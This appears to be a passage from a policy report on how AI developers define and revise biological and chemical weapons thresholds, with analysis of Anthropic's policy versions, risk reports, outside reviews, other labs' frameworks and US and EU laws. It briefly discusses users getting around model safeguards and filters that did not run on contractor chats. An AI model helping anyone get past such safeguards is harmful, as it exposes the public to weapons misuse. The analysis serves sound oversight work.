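Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and company staff with security clearances would share classified intelligence and company findings every day. It would also run classified tests of AI models and give companies a regular channel for reporting suspicious behaviour. She wants it to begin with biology. Companies would contribute patterns of suspicious activity and high-risk requests, but not identifiable user logs. The government could not use what companies shared to punish them, and the centre would have no role in law enforcement or in collecting foreign intelligence.

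Of the three remedies, this one addresses the information problem most directly. In the military case, analysts could have compared the application with intelligence on the institute. They might still have failed to establish its purpose, since a government can hide a weapons programme from other governments too.

One weakness is that few people could take part. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and to consist only of US citizens, and considers it unrealistic to spread sensitive information widely within the companies. Most company staff and all outside researchers would therefore not know why a threat model had changed. The centre could issue summaries at a lower level of classification, as Hersman recommends, and a company could publish the change without the reason, for example by announcing that its tests now assume a team of ten specialists instead of three. Researchers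 could use the new assumption, but they would have to take it on trust.

Trust between AI companies and the US government is low. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for 18 days over what the company called a narrow way around its safeguards. Hersman writes that the government's handling of such controls seems "punitive and arbitrary". A company that has been through this may hesitate to report its own problems, even with legal protection.

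In July 2026 the centre was still a proposal. A presidential memorandum of 5 June had given agencies 120 days to build partnerships with industry, including ones for sharing threat intelligence, but it did not specifically direct them to create such a centre.

#### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced its AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for using their models. The government's announcement, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

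If the UK's AI biosecurity lab succeeds, an attack should kill fewer people, which would lower the estimate of harm in the threat model. A company still could not learn from earlier detection who is planning an attack or what they have. In November the Hindustan Times reported that the lab also aims to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, which could eventually involve work on actors and pathways. But Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported on 24 October that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge. Developers should not lower their estimates of harm until the lab has produced something that works.

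#### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, alongside a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

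The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly discussed dangers other than biological or chemical misuse. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. He said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution counted deliberate attacks that use AI among the possible incidents, which could in principle cover a biological attack by a third party.

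The channel might therefore help after a terrorist attack, when each government might suspect the other. It is much less likely to reveal a state programme, because neither government has a reason to report its own. The accompanying dialogue may be more useful to developers. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods. If Chinese and American developers used similar tests, they could at least compare what their models can do, though both governments would probably keep the most sensitive biological tests to themselves.

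On 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen later that month, he reported an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this understanding.

### Keeping politics out of the threshold

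None of these remedies will soon let companies reliably identify who wants a biological or chemical weapon. Companies could instead base capability thresholds only on what a model can do for someone with specified skills and resources, and use political events to decide who gets access and how closely to monitor them. A war or a failed summit would then not invalidate tests and long studies.

The earlier invented example, in which attacks succeed 12% of the time with public tools and 15% with a new model, shows what this separation would have to achieve. Suppose ten groups attempt an attack over a decade, so the model adds 0.3 expected successes. Then a war raises the number of attempts to 30.

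| | Before the war | During the war |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 30 |
| Uplift per attempt | 3 points | 3 points |
| Expected successes without the model | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Expected successes with the model | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Added by the model | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The uplift is the same in both columns, so earlier studies remain valid. But the model now adds three times as many successes. If the developer had been willing to accept at most 0.5 added successes, it would now have to act. It could lower its threshold or keep the model away from at least 14 of the 30 groups, which would bring the added successes down to 0.48 or less.

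Restricting access is faster than setting a new threshold. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 wrongly blocked about 85% fewer ordinary biology questions after an update in August 2026, and that the company began to give vetted life scientists more access in September. A company could tighten access just as quickly. A new threshold would require new tests, and the political situation might have changed again by the time they were ready.

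But the September cases show that access controls can fail. The operator in the military case returned within days of a ban. The filters worked better in the first two cases because they screen the request, whoever sends it. If a company relied on excluding suspicious users and relaxed its filters for everyone else, anyone who successfully posed as a legitimate customer would face only the relaxed filters. So developers should add access rules on top of the safeguards that the threshold requires, and should assume that some hostile users will get in.

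A threshold also cannot be completely free of geopolitics, because somebody has to decide which actors it covers. Setting one for novices or for state programmes requires a judgment that lone attackers matter or a judgment about governments. The developer can limit the effect of the news by describing actors through attributes like Zhang's. Researchers can use a description such as "ten specialists with a laboratory and three years" for a long time, whichever government employs the specialists. Intelligence about a new kind of actor could still justify adding a class, but more attempts by an existing class would not change the definition.

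Keeping current events out of the threshold also protects it from political pressure. During a tense period, officials could cite the same events to argue for a stricter threshold, because hostile states are more active, or a looser one, so that domestic companies can stay ahead. Access decisions face the same pressure, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed, so companies and governments should state in advance what would justify restricting or restoring access.

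The separation works worst for open models. Nobody can recall them, so their developers cannot respond if a war breaks out a year later. They have to consider future political conditions before release, when they know least about them. In the example above, a developer that expected ten attempts would have published the model, and the war would then have pushed the added risk past the limit. Developers of open models should therefore plan for considerably more attempts, and by better-equipped actors, than they see today.

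## How developers have revised their thresholds since 2023

Developers can rewrite a threshold even when it does not depend on political events. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026, and it keeps a changelog where outsiders can see what it changed and usually why.

| Version | In force from | Main change for biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First safety levels, with a commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind |
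| 2.0 | October 2024 | A reasoned case replaces tests named in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop certain insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrite: thresholds for known and novel weapons, risk reports, no commitment to pause |
| 3.1 and 3.2 | April 2026 | None to the weapons thresholds |
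| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | None to the weapons thresholds |

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with safeguards to match what a model could do. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It promised to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, and to have the tests for each level ready by the time it was building models at the level below.

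A year later, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with this policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had not used basic techniques for getting the best answers out of a model, and the tests in one field were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. In version 2.0, Anthropic dealt with two of these problems by relaxing the rules. It lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. It argued that quarterly testing left its teams too little time to improve the tests, and that nobody could yet say how large the margin should be. Both reasons are plausible, but with a longer interval, a dangerous ability could also go unnoticed for longer.

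Version 2.0 also separated the thresholds from the tests. Anthropic had previously named its tests in advance, but now it had to argue from the best available evidence that a model was far enough from a threshold. It explained that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold requires, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change allowed a threshold to stay the same while the tests improved, which suits research groups running long studies. The drawback is that outsiders find an argument harder to check than a test score.

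In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes. A model that crossed it would need safeguards beyond ASL-3. In the same version of its policy, the company dropped its promise to prepare the next level's tests in advance and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the standard required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version exempted all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic justified the change by its threat model, in which the main danger was large numbers of people getting an unfiltered model. It argued that a widely shared way around the filters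 was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it only eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

### Why Anthropic moved to risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps capability thresholds but changes what happens when a model crosses one. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. If a model can help novices make known weapons, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. If a model can help make novel weapons, Anthropic will extend equally strong protections to more kinds of use. Only the industry recommendations include security good enough to stop most states from stealing a model.

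Anthropic said the main problem with yes-or-no thresholds was that a model could fall into a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests alone could not show that the risk was high, and better evidence, such as the 2025 laboratory trial, took too long to collect and was still ambiguous.

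Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the new policy in February, describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Every participant made critical mistakes. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with an unfiltered Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8 times for requiring ASL-3 safeguards, but the 63% had a margin of error of 13 points, and a true score of 76% would be just over three times the internet group's.

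Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 anyway as a precaution, because it could not rule out the need for them. But the company admits that because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other developers and governments to act as well.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in before models reached the higher levels. Governments moved slowly, and one company may be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. RAND describes the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund report a further reason for the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

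Ambiguous tests are a good reason to stop treating a threshold as a yes-or-no question, but a much weaker reason to promise less once a model has crossed it. Anthropic justifies promising less mostly by arguing that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful competitors. Another possible remedy for the incentive problem was to let an independent body decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

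Anthropic's risk reports cover its models together and describe each threat model, the evidence about capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The overall ratings can therefore reflect a failed safeguard as well as a stronger model. But the ratings are words such as "very low" and "low", so readers can't tell how much the risk has changed when a rating moves from one to the other.

### The two weapons threat models in the 2026 reports

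In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons higher than the risk from known ones, although it thought its best model was less capable of helping with novel weapons.

| | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Moderately resourced teams, for example with expert backing |
| What AI could add | Enough help to raise novices to the level of experts | Work like that of a team of world-class experts |
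| Claude Opus 4.6 | May have crossed the threshold | Has not crossed it |
| Safeguards | ASL-3 filters, user vetting and security | Monitoring of capabilities; filters not yet extended to all relevant uses |
| Risk | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The safeguards explain much of the difference. Anthropic had aimed its strongest filters at known weapons, so its low rating for novel weapons depended on the limits of the model's abilities. Extending the filters to every relevant use could block a lot of valuable biology research, and Anthropic was unsure whether the benefit to society would justify that loss.

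For known weapons, Anthropic assumes that a novice would need months and would have to ask dozens of questions over several weeks. It therefore worries most about ways around its filters that work reliably on many different questions. It concedes that a novice might instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. The filters would still offer some protection in that case, but Anthropic would have less confidence in them.

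Anthropic prioritizes biological agents that could cause a pandemic. It argues that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. Hersman and Nelson, however, consider chemical attacks more likely than a pandemic. Anthropic could accept their estimate and still put pandemics first because a pandemic could kill more people, but readers could then learn little from its rating about the risk of a smaller chemical attack.

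The February report also explains why Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds, which Williams and Freund found unexplained in the policy itself. In a footnote, Anthropic reasons that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, because access to materials is the main obstacle to developing nuclear and radiological ones.

The threat model for novel weapons was much less developed. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most. Its evidence was mixed. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. But when experts used a model to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic considered enough to rule out serious danger.

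By the time Anthropic published its second report on 14 August 2026, it was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly helping people obtain and use chemical or biological weapons, according to the investment site Webull. The description fits CB-1. *CB Threat Models* records that Anthropic had judged earlier in the year that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. The change had little practical effect because the ASL-3 safeguards were already in place.

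Those safeguards had a serious gap, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, links the discovery of this gap to a higher risk rating for known weapons, though one no higher than "low". The rating for novel weapons apparently stayed the same.

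The gap had existed for about nine months when Anthropic issued its February rating, so the company had overestimated its protection. The correction concerned the safeguards and required no change to the actor, the pathway or the threshold. Someone who saw only the new rating might think the models had become more dangerous, so developers should always specify which part of an assessment has changed.

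### The new threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic has not changed the wording of CB-1 since version 3.0. It rewrote CB-2 after three months, in version 3.3, and kept the new text in version 3.4.

| | Old wording (February 2026) | New wording (since May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" |
| Actor | "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", as an example | "a well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
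| Scope of the work | "create/obtain and deploy" | The whole process, from design to deployment |
| Harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |

Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is more help than the old wording required. The threshold also now covers less harmful weapons, down to those about as harmful as COVID-19. Four hypothetical models show how this changes the result.

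| What the model can do | Old CB-2 | New CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the time an expert team needs to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19, without replacing its leading specialist | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
| Replace the specialist in design but not in later stages, for the same weapon | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
| Replace the specialist throughout, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |
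| Replace the specialist throughout, for a weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Crossed | Crossed |

For real models, the higher bar on help probably matters more. Anthropic has argued that its models fall short of the threshold mainly because they cannot help experts enough, and much less because the resulting weapon would be too weak. In the February report, for example, specialists who questioned Opus 4.6 generally found that it made research faster and broader, but also that it was overconfident, invented references and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. A much better model could meet the old standard of significant help long before it could replace a leading specialist.

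Claude Mythos Preview may have come closer to the old threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, it could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic previously had to decide whether such savings amounted to significant help, but under the new wording they count only if the team can also do without the specialist. Anthropic had not found that any model crossed the old threshold, so the change did not reverse a published finding.

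In the document accompanying Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the new wording a "clarification" of what it had always meant and said its earlier arguments that models did not cross CB-2 would still work. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, points out that Anthropic reached this conclusion by itself and did not redo the earlier analyses.

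Anthropic is probably right about most of the old arguments, because a model that gives an expert team little help cannot replace the team's best specialist. But an argument would fail if it relied on the harm being no worse than COVID-19, and Anthropic has not shown for each model that the argument did not rely on this. Evidence that a new model cannot replace a specialist also does not show that the model would have stayed below the old threshold.

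The new wording is at least easier to test. A trial comparing teams that have a specialist with teams that have AI would test it directly, whereas the earlier phrase, "significantly help", never specified how much help was enough.

### What critics said about the rewrite

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0 dropped this language. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

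Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. As Williams and Freund explain, version 1.0 let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, though, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who thought the commitment was binding. Those people have a fair complaint, even though the text allowed the change.

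Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mainly because they thought Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more positively. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They also welcome the reports' coverage of models Anthropic uses only internally, and note that none of the existing safeguards became weaker.

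This comparison depends on how much good a pause would have done. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they thought little was lost. But they wrote that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have prompted others to act. Someone who gives that signal more weight could reasonably conclude that Anthropic should have kept the promise and strengthened it by removing the exception.

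Williams and Freund are less satisfied with the risk reports as a way to hold Anthropic to account. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of the published version. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if Anthropic had heavily redacted a report on a model capable of automating AI research. Since version 3.2, Anthropic must also get one if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. A finding about weapons, however serious, does not by itself require a review. They suggest that Anthropic could at least have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

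### Outside review of the finding on Claude Mythos 5.1

The new CB-2 threshold relies heavily on expert judgment, as Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 shows. The company concluded that the model could not replace the specialists a weapons team would need, mainly because it failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that the model probably had not crossed the threshold, but they found the evidence limited.

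Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the exercises that mattered most, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually strict or lenient expert could noticeably change the overall impression. The reviewers also found no new automated test for CB-2 since the one Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.8 on 28 May. The company will need such tests if releases continue at the current pace, because they are quicker than expert exercises.

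They also questioned one of the automated tests, which gave people and the model the same biological design task. People could spend two to three hours on it, which the reviewers valued at $150 to $250 an hour, or $300 to $750 in total. The model could use a million tokens (the units of text that AI models process), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can process more text, so the score may understate what Mythos 5.1 can do. Anthropic could check this by rerunning the test with a token budget several times larger.

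The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities before release, although it had given outsiders a near-final version to assess other risks. SecureBio has already reviewed a recent Anthropic risk report with access to non-public information, so outside experts can do this kind of work. If such a reviewer had also judged Mythos 5.1 against the old CB-2, readers would know whether the new wording changed the result.

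### OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

Other developers have also rewritten their thresholds, though less often than Anthropic.

| Company | Versions compared | What changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Draft of December 2023 and framework of April 2025 | Four levels became two, and the test for help to experts became stricter | Helping novices make known weapons counts as High |
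| Meta | Frameworks of 2025 and 2026 | Comparison with a reference class of similar models | Threat scenarios as the basis for thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | First version of May 2024 and third version of September 2025 | Separate thresholds for amateurs and experts became one | Thresholds tied to named "critical capability levels" |

In OpenAI's 2023 draft framework, a model reached High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of biological or chemical threat. Since April 2025, helping an expert counts only at the Critical level, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. A model that helped an expert create a moderately dangerous new weapon would have reached High under the draft, but under the later framework this ability would meet neither threshold. OpenAI wanted a simpler scheme in which each level led to specific safeguards. It also made the threshold for helping novices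 more precise by fixing 2021 as the baseline year.

OpenAI published the new framework one day before it released o3, which it judged to be below High. The released version of o3 probably would not have reached the old level for help to experts either, but the company published no side-by-side comparison to settle the question.

Meta's first framework, published in 2025, gave its highest rating to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model would not qualify if an attacker could do the same with other tools. In its 2026 framework, Meta still starts from scenarios but considers how much a model would contribute to them. Keeping the scenarios should make old tests easier to reuse, provided that Meta has not changed the scenarios' content, most of which it does not publish.

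The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for amateurs making known biological weapons and another for experts making new ones. By 2025 the company had replaced both with a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the September 2025 version, a model crosses this threshold if its help to actors with low or moderate resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of an attack multiplied by its consequences, so the new threshold is close to a risk threshold and similarly hard to measure.

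All three companies have therefore kept a threshold for people with limited resources or training, as Anthropic has. They have changed their treatment of experts and novel weapons much more, which is understandable because there is little evidence about either. A research group that needs a stable question for several years would be safer studying novices and known weapons.

### Telling a better description from a weaker promise

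A developer should correct its threat model when it learns something new about weapons, whether or not one of its AI models is close to a threshold. But if it wants to avoid expensive safeguards, it has most reason to change the threshold when a model is close. Outsiders cannot see the developer's motive, but they can check four things.

A threshold revision just before a release deserves more scrutiny, especially if the new model might have crossed the old threshold. But timing alone proves little, because pre-release tests often expose faults in a threshold, and nearly any revision by a company that releases a model every month or two will fall close to a release.

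Better knowledge should sometimes make a threshold stricter and sometimes looser. If every revision makes it harder for a model to cross, the developer is probably relaxing its standard. A developer can also keep the same threshold but require less once a model reaches it, so readers also have to check whether those requirements changed.

A developer can justify changing its description of a threat with evidence such as a new study, an incident or a detailed argument about a bottleneck. The cost of safeguards or pressure from competitors can justify changing what it promises to do, but neither shows that the old description was wrong.

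A developer that revises a threshold should apply the new wording to its older models and the old wording to its newest one. If the results are the same, the change was a clarification in practice. If they differ, the developer should explain which result it now considers mistaken. This check deserves the most weight because it shows directly whether the change affected any decision.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic replaced its threshold for help to state programmes with the first version of CB-2. It reworded CB-2 in version 3.3.

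| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The same month in which Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the old threshold | Two days before the document on Opus 4.8 |
| Direction | Mostly harder to cross, with a weaker response afterwards | More help required, less harm required, same response |
| Evidence | Mainly competition, slow governments and ambiguous tests | A one-line reason in the changelog |
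| Earlier models | Opus 4.6 judged against the new threshold and found to be below it | Old arguments carried over without new analyses |

Under Version 3.0, crossing the new threshold no longer committed Anthropic to safeguards beyond ASL-3. A model that greatly sped up a state's work on a known weapon could have crossed the earlier threshold, but it would cross neither CB-1, which concerns people with basic training, nor CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. The new threshold was broader in one respect, because it covered expert teams outside governments. Anthropic said openly that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", and its reasons may justify them, but those reasons do not show that help to state programmes had become less dangerous.

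The case against version 3.3 is weaker. The threshold became easier to cross in some ways and harder in others, the response to crossing it stayed the same, and the new text is more precise and probably describes the threat better. But Anthropic gave almost no evidence for it, and its next models are more likely to be affected by the change that made the threshold harder to cross, which requires a model to provide more help. The company could remove most of the doubt by judging Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 against both wordings and publishing the results. If any of them had crossed the old threshold but not the new one, Anthropic would have to explain why that much help to an expert team no longer requires stronger safeguards.

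## Who reviews the threat model, when, and what sets off a revision

Anthropic decided for itself when to rewrite its threshold for novel weapons. Its current policy sets no date for reviewing thresholds and lists no event that would require the company to change one. A developer that wants to bind itself more firmly can schedule reviews. It can also specify revision triggers in advance, which are events or findings that require it to review its threat model.

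### Calendars and triggers

A fixed review schedule is easy to follow and to check. Outsiders can see whether a review due in June took place, and a research group can try to finish a study before the next review. Regular reviews also make a company re-examine assumptions that nobody has complained about. But if something changes a week after a yearly review, the company may use an outdated threat model for almost a year.

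Triggers can work much faster, provided that somebody notices the event and the company admits that it counts.

| Trigger | Who would notice first | Why no review might follow |
|---|---|---|
| A model does much better on difficult biology tasks | The developer | The developer decides how much better is enough |
| A filter stops working | The developer, if it checks | Anthropic's filters did not run on contractors' conversations for about 11 months |
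| A trial finds that AI helps novices complete laboratory work | The researchers | The developer can argue that the tasks or participants don't match its threat model |
| A government drops a control on materials | Anyone who follows the law | Nobody at the company may have the job of watching for it |
| A state starts a weapons programme | Intelligence agencies | The finding may stay classified |

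A company has the least reason to admit that a trigger has occurred when doing so would lead to expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund saw this incentive problem in Anthropic's old thresholds. Triggers are therefore more reliable if outsiders can check whether they have occurred. For example, "an independent trial finds that AI at least doubles novices' success rate" is a better trigger than "capabilities increase significantly".

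Triggers can also go off too often. If every new model led to a full revision, a company that releases one every month or two would never have a stable threat model. A trigger should start a review of only the part of the threat model it affects, and the review may end without any change.

Scheduled reviews and triggers work better together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company reviews its threat model once a year, and a sudden change comes at a random time between reviews. On average, the next review is six months away. If the company also has a trigger that works 70% of the time and leads to a review one month after the change, the average delay falls to about 2.5 months (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6). Reviewing every six months without a trigger would give an average delay of three months, so in this example adding an unreliable trigger shortens the delay slightly more than doubling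 the number of scheduled reviews would.

### How long to wait between revisions

A simple rule shows what the best interval depends on. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose each revision costs C, in staff time and repeated tests. Right after a revision the threat model is accurate and causes no loss. As it ages, the monthly loss grows steadily at rate k, so after *t* months the loss is *kt* per month. Over an interval of T months the loss rises from zero to *kT*, and the total is the area of a triangle, *kT²/2*. Adding the cost of one revision and dividing by T gives the average monthly cost:

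*Average monthly cost = C/T + kT/2*

A longer interval spreads the cost of the revision over more months, but the threat model gets further out of date. The sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

*T = √(2C/k)*

With C = 60 and k = 1.2, the best interval is √100, or 10 months. If the threat changes four times as fast, k is 4.8 and the best interval is √25, or five months.

| Interval | Average monthly cost, k = 1.2 | Average monthly cost, k = 4.8 |
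|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21.8 | 27.2 |
| 5 months | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| 10 months | 12.0 | 30.0 |
| 12 months | 12.2 | 33.8 |

At the slower rate, a yearly revision costs hardly more than the ideal one. At the faster rate it costs about 40% more.

A company using this rule would probably underestimate both C and k. C should include the burden a revision puts on other people, such as research groups that have to redo a study and people who had relied on the old text, which was thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's rewrite. If that burden added another 180, C would be 240 and the best interval at the slower rate would double to 20 months. The company may also underestimate k, because it wouldn't bear most of the harm from an attack. Underestimating C makes it revise too often, while underestimating k makes it revise too rarely, and it's hard to know which effect would be larger.

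The rule also assumes that every revision is equally good. Rushed work is often worse, as Anthropic found with its quarterly tests, so very short intervals may have greater drawbacks than the formula implies.

The rule doesn't work for sudden changes because it assumes the loss grows steadily. If a new kind of AI agent suddenly makes a bottleneck much easier to overcome, the loss may be close to zero for four months and then very large. No fixed interval suits that pattern, and the loss depends mostly on how quickly the company notices the change.

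Catastrophic losses are a more serious problem for the formula. To estimate k, the company would have to multiply a tiny chance of an attack by an enormous harm, and nobody knows the chance even roughly. If the true k were 100 times higher than the company thought, the best interval would be one month instead of 10. The formula also averages over time, as though years of saved staff time could make up for a mass-casualty attack. Scheduled reviews are reasonable for slow changes, such as gradually improving free tools, but a sudden change that could contribute to many deaths should trigger its own review.

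### What the laws require

California's SB 53 relies mainly on scheduled reviews. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must review their published framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", according to Public.Law's copy of the main section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The framework must also describe "any criteria that trigger updates". Developers choose the criteria, and the word "any" may allow them to have none.

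A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term, and some changes are hard to judge. One of Meta's 2025 scenarios concerned small groups who could carry out complex laboratory work consistently. Meta's 2026 framework replaced it with a scenario about making otherwise low-impact attacks worse. To a lawyer, this might look like a small edit to one line of a table, but a researcher who had designed a laboratory trial around the old scenario would have to start again. A sensible definition would count a change as material if it alters the result for any existing model or requires a different test or safeguard.

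The 30-day limit also lets a developer loosen a threshold, release a model under the new wording and explain the change later. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases the model, so readers would at least see the conclusion. It may redact the justification where necessary to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

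California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets part of the threat model in law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers several routes to such harm, including expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. This yearly review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

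New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Large developers must review and update their frameworks every year, and republish them with a justification after "material" changes, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The pending amendment discussed in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gave them 30 days to republish. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely tracks California's in many respects, so a company that already complies in California can probably use much the same procedure in New York.

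The EU Code of Practice is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) reports that Meta declined to sign. Signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a state-of-the-art safety framework. The Code emphasizes triggers more than California's law does. METR's template based on the Code (2025) has separate sections for what triggers an assessment of the framework, what the assessment covers, and a changelog.

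OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the Code. It assesses the framework at least every 12 months and publishes its reasons for material updates within 30 days. For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI also updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risk "has been materially undermined". The framework's examples are further training that materially changes a model's abilities, new uses that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.

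| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code, as OpenAI applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | Yearly | At least every 12 months |
| What counts as material | Undefined | "Material" changes, much as in California | For model reports, anything that materially undermines the basis for accepting the risk |
| Published reasons | Within 30 days | Within 30 days, in the pending amendment | Within 30 days, in a changelog |

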